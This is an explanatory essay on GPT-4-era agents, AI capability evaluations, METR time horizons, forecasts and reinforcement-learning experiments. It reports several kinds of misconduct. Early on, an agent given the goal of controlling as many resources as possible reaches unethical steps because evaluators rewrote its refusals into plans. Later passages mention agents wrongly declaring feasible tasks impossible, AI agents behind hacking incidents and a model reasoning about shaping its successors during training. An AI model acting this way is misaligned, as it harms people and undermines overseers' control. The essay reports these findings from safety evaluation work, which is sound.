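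The agents took many sensible steps. They wrote working code, found information online and recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained the problem. They did badly when they had to diagnose a problem themselves. They often blamed a password when the fault was in their code, and one agent ended more than half of its failed tasks in a repetitive loop. When handing work to a copy of themselves, they left out details the copy needed. Claude, asked to make sure its own scaffold always restarted, tried to test this by killing the scaffold, which would have shut Claude down in a real installation.

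The study measured whether the agents could do these things, not whether a model would choose to. The simplest agent's prompt gave it the ultimate goal of controlling as many resources as possible. When a model refused an unethical step, an overseer changed the refusal to a statement that the model would make a plan. This happened ten times in the password run.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate themselves, and that casual users without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely to bring them close. They explicitly did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models. A year later, OpenAI ran its own replication tests on GPT-4o, including one that required loading an open language model onto a rented cloud service. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model completed some substeps but none of the tasks in 100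 trials.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

The public also experimented with GPT-4's autonomy, on a much larger scale and with less care. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built a simpler one at about the same time. According to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023), Nakajima had wanted to automate a whole company, and a friend who saw his prototype named it BabyAGI.

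Programs of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. The user types in a goal, such as researching a new product.
2. GPT-4 breaks the goal into a list of tasks.
3. The program sends GPT-4 the first task, along with relevant notes from a database that serves as its memory.
4. GPT-4 replies with an action, such as a web search or a piece of code, and the program carries it out.
5. The program saves the result, then asks GPT-4 to add any new tasks and put the list in order.
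6. The program returns to step 3 until the list is empty or the user stops it.

In Nakajima's original version, GPT-4 only wrote text about each task. Other developers soon added the ability to carry out actions. Within weeks, people were using such programs to look for sales leads, prepare for podcasts and debug software.

The programs rarely got much further. They pursued tangents, left work half finished or repeated the same steps, and most of their useful results were ones GPT-4 could already produce in an ordinary chat. The weak point was probably step 5, where GPT-4 had to judge its own progress. If it recorded a failed task as finished, or misunderstood why something had failed, it based all its later plans on that mistake. In a chat, the user would usually notice and correct the mistake, but in the loop no user was checking, and GPT-4 was poor at backtracking by itself.

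*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark published that November, measured the effect with 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as looking up how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. On the easiest level, Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop, scored 14%, compared with 9% for GPT-4 alone. On the middle level, it scored 0.4%, compared with 2.6%, and took nearly 12 minutes per question, compared with about 9 seconds. The loop had made GPT-4 worse at the longer tasks for which people wanted an agent. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 was the cause, so this is evidence about one early program, not about every possible loop.

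Auto-GPT also prompted a prediction that if a model was going to be dangerous at all, it would be dangerous with just a simple wrapper. The argument was that people would put any capable model in a loop within weeks, so developers could not rely on it remaining a passive tool. Some observers welcomed such programs because they thought it better to discover the problems of agents while the models were weak than to let unused ability build up until someone released it all at once in a stronger model.

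The prediction was right about how quickly people would build agents, and GPT-4 in a simple wrapper was not dangerous in the way that had been feared. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that he thought the most immediate risk with GPT-4 was an accidental large bill from OpenAI. But "or not at all" goes too far, because it assumes that a simple wrapper reveals nearly everything a model can do. Later wrappers got much more out of GPT-4 than Auto-GPT had.

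### GPT-4 and people on the same tasks

Three benchmarks from 2023, GAIA, WebArena and SWE-bench, became standard tests of agents. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a store-management system, and set 812 tasks on them. *SWE-bench* (2023) took bug reports and feature requests from real software projects and checked whether a model's changes to the code passed the project's tests.

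| Benchmark | People | GPT-4 | A later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 92% | 15%, with tools that a person chose | 65% (2025) |
| WebArena | 78% | 14% | 58% (January 2025) |
| SWE-bench | No score, but programmers had already fixed every problem | 1.3% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 81% (November 2025, on a checked subset) |

The 2025 GAIA figure comes from independent runs on the benchmark's public questions, reported in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). OpenAI's browsing agent achieved the later WebArena score, and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the later SWE-bench score. Stronger models have come out since, so these later scores understate what AI can do in December 2026.

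GPT-4 did worse on GAIA than its exam marks suggested. People took about 7 minutes on the easiest questions and 18 on the hardest, without expert knowledge. GPT-4 solved none of the hardest, even with tools. LeCun and his co-authors argue that AGI depends on being as robust as an average person at such questions. They thought a system that solved GAIA would arguably be a "Competent" AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues, one level above ChatGPT.

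In WebArena, the average human attempt took less than two minutes. Many of GPT-4's failures came from stopping too early. The instructions said to stop if a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly declared 55% of the possible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues also made several versions of each kind of task, and GPT-4 was inconsistent across them. Among the 61 kinds on which a model had some success, it completed every version of only four. Its performance was similarly uneven when researchers altered familiar puzzles.

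A careful person would probably score higher than the 78% reported for humans on WebArena, so the gap between GPT-4 and people was if anything wider than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues got that figure from five computer science students, and half the students' failures were slips such as giving a distance when the task asked for a time. These slips are a reason to doubt *WebATLAS* (2025), which takes the 78% to mean that many WebArena tasks cannot be done.

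SWE-bench was hard for a different reason. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, too many for a context window, so a search program chose which files the model read. Under one common setting, the search missed every relevant file almost half the time. The model then had to write its changes in a strict format without running any code, and nearly three quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's answers were not valid edits. Even when given just the relevant passages, GPT-4 solved only 3.4% of the problems. Poor search therefore explains part of the low score, but not most of the difficulty.

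All three benchmarks suggest that the agents could handle only very short jobs by themselves. This fits METR's later estimate, reported by Understanding AI, that GPT-4 could do programming tasks that took people about 4 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was 12 hours.

### Help for a human attacker

An AI that can't finish a long task may still help a person finish one, so OpenAI asked outside specialists to try to misuse GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI reports that the model could explain security weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It was better at drafting deceptive emails if it was given accurate information about the target.

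The specialists compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines for research on weapons. GPT-4 saved them time, in some cases several hours without loss of accuracy, and they thought it would be most useful to people without scientific training. But its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially the long ones. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment.

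In January 2024, OpenAI published a controlled trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, used only the internet, and the other half used both the internet and GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of 10.

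GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The biologists used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals. The larger increase among biologists therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier view that GPT-4 would help novices most.

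"Not significant" is also weaker than "no effect", because each comparison involved only about 25 people on each side. Suppose that individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a figure chosen only for illustration. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 25 would then be

2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57

and the 95% margin of error would be about 1.1 points either way. An observed gain of 0.88 would be compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 2 points. A trial of this size can rule out a very large benefit, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

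RAND's study, which appeared the same month, gave small teams several weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The exercise was closer to what an attacker would do than a set of separate questions. But the main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so it was even less able to detect a modest effect.

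LeCun was therefore right that RAND had found no measurable help from the models of the time, although the study could not rule out some help. Both trials also assessed only written plans. Turning a plan into a weapon takes practical laboratory skill, so better plans might have added little to the danger.

### What a failed test can rule out

All of these results are lower bounds on what a model can do. Each test measures a model with a particular prompt, scaffold and amount of training, while the danger depends on the best combination that anyone might find. A failure shows only that one attempt to bring out an ability did not work.

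Changing the prompt alone can change the result. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the instruction to stop at impossible tasks, GPT-4's score on WebArena rose from 11.7% to 14.4%. Better scaffolds raised scores further without a larger underlying model. *WebOperator* (2025), which collects WebArena results for many agents, lists GPT-4 at 15% in one scaffold and 35.5% in another. On GAIA, *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 4% alone and 24% inside FRIDAY, an agent built around it.

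Further training may also uncover abilities. In the study by Kinniment and colleagues, the released GPT-4 completed four tasks and the pre-release version only one. *ARC Evals new report* suggests that training for other purposes can make a model better at replication tasks. The comparison between the two GPT-4 versions is not entirely clear, because the pre-release version also had a much shorter context window and so had access to less of its own work.

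The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Kinniment and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task, so they could easily have missed an ability that an agent shows only some of the time. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail a single trial four times out of five, but has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten trials. GPT-4o's 100 failures at replication tasks are much stronger evidence of inability, because a model with a true success rate of 3% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 100. More trials reduce the risk of mistaking bad luck for inability, but they don't show how the model would perform with a better scaffold.

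Testers can partly allow for uncertainty about future scaffolds by requiring a model to fall well short of dangerous abilities. The twelve tasks were easier than replication, and even the best agent failed eight of them, so a modest improvement in scaffolding would not have made GPT-4 dangerous. If GPT-4 had completed eleven, the same uncertainty would have been alarming. After the tests, developers had years to improve scaffolds for GPT-4, but its scores on WebArena stayed far below those of people, and no public evidence has emerged that anyone got it to replicate by itself.

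The margin was narrower for misuse, since a person can correct a model's mistakes and GPT-4 had already saved the specialists some time.

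## What GPT-4's successors did and how the forecasts fared

Agents running on GPT-4 in 2023 could finish only short jobs. Those who saw GPT-4 as an early form of general AI expected later models of the same kind to take on longer and harder work, while those who saw it as a minimal system expected them to get better at the tasks they were trained on and stall at the rest. METR, the group that grew out of the replication trials, has since developed the best-known measure of the length of jobs AI can do.

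### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as how long an AI can work alone, since agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near certainty on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

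*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the fraction *t*/*H* is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

GPT-4's horizon is about 3.5 minutes, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 37 seconds. Those two points give a *β* of about 0.8. The curve predicts that GPT-4 will complete about 9% of one-hour tasks and 2% of eight-hour tasks, so an occasional success on a long task is consistent with a short horizon.

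A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still consistently succeed at some and fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. Some tasks are much harder for it than others of the same length, as some ciphers were for GPT-4.

### From two seconds to more than half a day

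GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, GPT-3 had one of 9 seconds, and GPT-3.5 had one of 36 seconds. The best estimates for most later models come from a larger set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
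| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. On the newer tasks, it doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year at the 196-day rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

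The top of the range is very uncertain because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" by February. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

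The newest models are therefore hard to place. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reproduces an estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which the forecaster Benjamin Todd derived from a broader index of AI ability. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year and doubted that anyone could build the tasks to check it.

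METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the timings could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

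The series also has a flat stretch after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released a year later, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-4o reached only 5 or 6. At 80% success, Claude 3 Opus had a slightly shorter horizon than GPT-4. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached about 40 minutes. This looks like a sudden break, which would support the view that GPT-4-era models lacked something that only a new kind of training could supply.

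But a tenfold rise in time horizon can reflect a small gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of o1's jump fell within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the slower-looking climb through 2025 is better evidence of a large gain in ability.

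### Software tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are almost all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one, the agent must write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts needed nearly 24 hours on average. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into these problems but call it a mistake to measure difficulty by human time. GPT-4 illustrates the problem, since it could write a rhyming proof in seconds but couldn't reliably find words with "k" as the third letter. Part of METR's answer is that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves were very different.

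Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people is small and biased. METR had acknowledged that a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce and few mistakes do lasting damage. The people METR times also start each task with little context, like a new contractor, so someone who already knows a project would often be much faster.

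OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

Naam uses such records to argue that the benchmark badly misleads people. He calculates that at 80% success, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that start from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer. The criticism is fair, but choosing 80% exaggerates the contrast with the usual headline figures, which use 50%. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks puts its 50% horizon somewhere around two hours. The two thresholds give very different horizons because success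 on messy work seems to decline slowly as tasks get longer. Even two hours of messy work is far beyond GPT-4, which managed 3.5 minutes of tidy work.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But the best recent attempts were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

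### What the successors could do by December 2026

GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on a mathematics contest for schoolchildren. In October 2026 OpenAI ran one internal model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model resolved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using about three hours of computing for each solution. The next month, he reports in *AI #196* (2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

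Mowshowitz counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, or 719 after three withdrawals, which fall into 372 families of results. The model's results span more than one branch of mathematics. One limits where exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could lie, and another is a method for multiplying very large matrices in fewer steps, though it isn't yet faster in practice. Others concern graph colouring and the limits of what computers can solve.

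This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the minimal view, because a training set cannot contain a solution that nobody has found. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the best-known critics of the AI industry, argued before the October results that the year's mathematics was less novel than it looked. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they also blame the summer's hacking incidents on poor security and say that talk of runaway models lets companies avoid responsibility. They have a point about responsibility. On novelty, Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* (2026) describes a more careful version of the doubt, in which models excel at combining ideas from the whole literature but may be worse at true leaps. That could be true, but mathematicians had spent decades on these problems without being able to solve them by combining known ideas.

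Hacking by AI has also changed since 2023, when the best GPT-4 agent could not get a password out of a single student by email. By 2026 AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), these incidents led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the strongest models. If the victims' security was as poor as Gebru and Bender argue, the incidents are only a rough guide to the agents' skill.

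Automated research has progressed less evenly. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models, and models could not yet design a test that METR's researchers found useful.

METR found something similar with a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people still achieved larger gains per dollar than AI models on a large budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that human contributors spent the equivalent of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained nothing.

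Models already make a large difference, however, as assistants to human researchers. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the Indian Express, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam cites economists who think that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Staff with the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, far more than the company as a whole had sped up. Part of the gap may come from staff overrating a favourite tool, but the tasks that AI speeds up also soon have to wait for slower ones.

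Despite these abilities, METR's best guess in an October 2026 review was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. METR based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. That reasoning applies far more strongly to GPT-4, which was much weaker. It is less reassuring about later models, because Anthropic finished training two stronger internal ones between August and October. Strategic deception has also become less hypothetical, since Apollo Research reported in October that a recent model sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training will shape its successors.

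### Forecasts too vague to score

The best-known list of positions from 2023, IEEE Spectrum's table of 22 experts, is almost useless as a record of predictions. The magazine searched articles, books and social media, used its own judgment to assign each position, and invited anyone it had misread to complain. The table covers the likelihood of AGI and the risk of disaster, but an answer without a date or a definition of AGI can't be proved wrong, because it could still come true later.

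Brooks came closest to making a testable claim when he said that AI was no nearer to AGI than it had been thirty years earlier. His claim has held up poorly. The models that now solve open problems use the kind of network he was dismissing, and he would have to argue that none of their abilities bring AGI any nearer. Yudkowsky saw AGI as imminent. Whether he was right depends on how AGI is defined. Chen and colleagues think it has arrived, but GPT-5 scored only 57% on the scale on which GPT-4 scored 27%.

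A larger survey has a similar weakness. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Its panel had surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, and asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Some 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The result doesn't show that experts reject language models, though people often cite it as proof, because the question was ambiguous. Reasoning models had been public for only about six months, and a respondent could have taken "current approaches" to mean just more text and bigger networks, or to include the new reinforcement learning too. If respondents read the phrase narrowly, most of them agreed with the companies, which were already changing their methods. They may yet be wrong if they meant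 reinforcement learning too, but the question set no deadline.

LeCun's remarks of January 2024 included both kinds of claim. He said that language models could plan only things they had been trained on. As a forecast about their successors, this looks wrong, because a long proof takes planning and no model can have trained on proofs that nobody had found. He also said that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, which nobody can check until a system reaches that level by an agreed definition. The early-form side's comparison with ENIAC was no more exact. It implied only that later models would be better at the same sort of thing, so it would have failed only if progress had nearly stopped.

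### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis made much bolder claims. His 2023 forecast about much larger models was never tested because training methods changed. In early 2025, he predicted in *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, with enough detail for readers to check much of the forecast.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
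| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | Wrong about the product; untested for size alone |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | Partly right, though models are improving at judgment |
| Agents will go on losing their way in long, complex tasks | Wrong at the lengths he was discussing |
| Reports that AI has made discoveries by itself will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics |
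| Language models will remain tools into the 2030s | Not yet due |

The GPT-5 forecast is hard to judge because OpenAI's method changed. Ruthenis was thinking of a model trained with 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. He suspected that OpenAI would instead give the name to a combination of its existing products, and GPT-5 did rely heavily on the reasoning methods of earlier models. He was wrong about how good GPT-5 would be, but he may have been right that size alone would not have made it that good.

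He was more clearly wrong about agency. He thought models in 2025 were as bad at staying on course as GPT-3.5 and had only memorised more templates. After looking at METR's tasks, he also concluded that the apparent progress was due to the tasks being tidy. OpenAI's records partly support him about tidiness, but GPT-3.5 could never have completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research jobs, as a later agent did. He also argued that if language models had any beginnings of real autonomy, a simple program like Auto-GPT would have brought them out in 2023. That now looks like a bad inference, because developers produced much of the missing persistence by changing the training.

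To his credit, Ruthenis said in advance what would count against his view. He doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to mathematics being "solved", and wrote that if they did, the rest of his predictions might fail too. Mathematics has not been solved, and P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science, is still open. But a single model solved 90 of the top 500 open problems, which is close enough to his exception that he can hardly treat it as a minor miss. In the comments he had given about 20% to a scenario in which people build something powerful out of models that can solve only short mathematical and coding puzzles, but by the end of 2026 models could solve longer ones.

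### Forecasts precise enough to fail

The most useful forecasts named a task and a date. They tended to underestimate progress on work that a computer can check and to overestimate it on messy work.

The clearest underestimates were in mathematics. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged the models to be at about the level of contest problems. Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), notes that this was out of date by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Litt's scepticism was more valuable than most because he had also made a major bet on what AI would be unable to do in mathematics. He conceded the bet that summer.

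Forecasters who expected rapid progress also underestimated it. The METR researcher who now guesses 100 hours had thought a 24-hour horizon plausible for the end of 2026, but dropped that view after seeing what agents did in February. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to 2.

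The enthusiasts' forecasts did worse on messy work. In April 2025 people were sharing a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Marcus and Davis ridiculed it. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so Marcus and Davis were right about that deadline. OpenAI's tasks are a rough substitute for "the messiest cognitive tasks", but the results probably overstate how well AI would do elsewhere, since most workplaces have less experience with it.

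*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that, for real research tasks, this length is more than 100 times too high. Yet Mowshowitz observes that a twofold speed-up in AI research puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. If both are right, research sped up without agents that can work alone for months, and the scenario was more accurate about when the speed-up would happen than about how.

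One forecast from 2023 held up because it was about what an achievement would mean. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. Patel concedes in *Grant Sanderson* (2026) that this was right. Models reached the gold standard in 2025, and people still had to launch training runs and choose research directions. For the same reason, neither side can settle whether GPT-4-era models were early general AI by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis.

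### Why both sides can claim the successors

GPT-4's successors are still built around a Transformer first trained to predict text, to which developers then added reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools. People who see GPT-4 as an early form of general AI can cite the shared core, while those who see it as a minimal system can cite how much developers had to add.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters, verification and other symbolic tools. He calls it a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules that he has long recommended. Tools do help, as they helped GPT-4 with shuffled alphabets. But in most of these systems the language model writes the code, controls when it runs and interprets the output. Supporting his claim would require showing that an older model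 catches up when given the same tools. GPT-4 had a code interpreter in 2023 and could not do anything comparable to what newer systems do.

GPT-4.5 counts somewhat against the view that GPT-4 was an early form of general AI. Released by OpenAI in early 2025, it was the closest thing to a pure test of size, since it was a much larger model without the new reasoning training. Ruthenis judged it only subtly better than GPT-4, though he said it slightly exceeded his expectations. His judgment and the flat horizons of 2023 and 2024 suggest that simply making GPT-4 bigger would not have produced the systems of 2026, at least not by now.

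Whether the forecast failed therefore depends on the version. Neither the claim that a larger version of the same network would never reach AGI nor the claim that no Transformer trained only on text would do so has been refuted. The claim that no system built on a language model could reason its way to a new result, regardless of training, was wrong. Byrnes's claim falls in between, because it covers later kinds of training but concerns work such as running a company alone. Agents still struggle with judgment, as his view predicts, though how quickly they are improving counts somewhat against it.

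In less than four years, language models went from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an enormous gain in ability. How much of that ability the base model already had depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mostly makes a model better at using existing ones.

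## Experiments on what later training added

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether the training that turns base models into reasoning models creates new abilities or mostly helps models use abilities they already have. They give models many attempts at the same problems before and after this training. If it mostly helps models use existing abilities, GPT-4 may have contained much of what its successors later showed, which favours the early-form view. The minimal view is right that GPT-4 lacked these abilities if the training created them.

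### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

The training needs a large set of problems and a program that marks the answers, either by comparing a final number with the known one or by running tests on code. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, often 8 or 16, each with its own chain of thought.
2. The program gives each answer 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning looks like.
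3. The training procedure compares each mark with the average mark for that problem.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

In a common version called GRPO, the strength of the adjustment for answer *i* depends on

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

where *rᵢ* is the answer's mark, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the marks for the problem. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

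The main reason to doubt that such training can create an ability is that the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves without help. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts. But success on easier problems also changes the model's parameters, and the changed model may then solve problems the original never could.

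### Measuring rare successes with pass@k

Ordinary accuracy is pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, as with the repeated replication trials. If a model solves a problem in 2% of samples, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%.

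Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers take *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* samples would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the share of selections in which every answer is wrong. If one of four samples is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, and pass@2 is 50%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

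Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them in 2% of attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it on the second to zero. The trained model's pass@1 is then 30%, compared with 2% for the base model. But with 256 attempts per problem (*k* = 256), the base model scores 99% and the trained model only 50%. Training has made the model much more reliable overall but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

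### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). For mathematics, they compared Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion) with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They used six benchmarks and up to 1,024 samples per problem. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images, though those models had already received some tuning before the reinforcement learning.

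The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On AIME 2024, a difficult American contest for school students, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

The claim that training adds no new solutions is better supported than the claim that it removes old ones. In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained one Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 new competition problems.

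| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, accuracy had more than doubled, but pass@256 had hardly changed. A clear drop in pass@256 appeared only with longer training. Three of the six training algorithms compared finished very slightly above the base model at pass@256.

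Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were not improbable under the base model. This suggests that the trained model was choosing among lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce, but they checked only two problems. They also found that a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every *k*. Later training can therefore add ability when it brings in reasoning from elsewhere.

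In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked 29 school word problems that a small Qwen base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after further training. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29.

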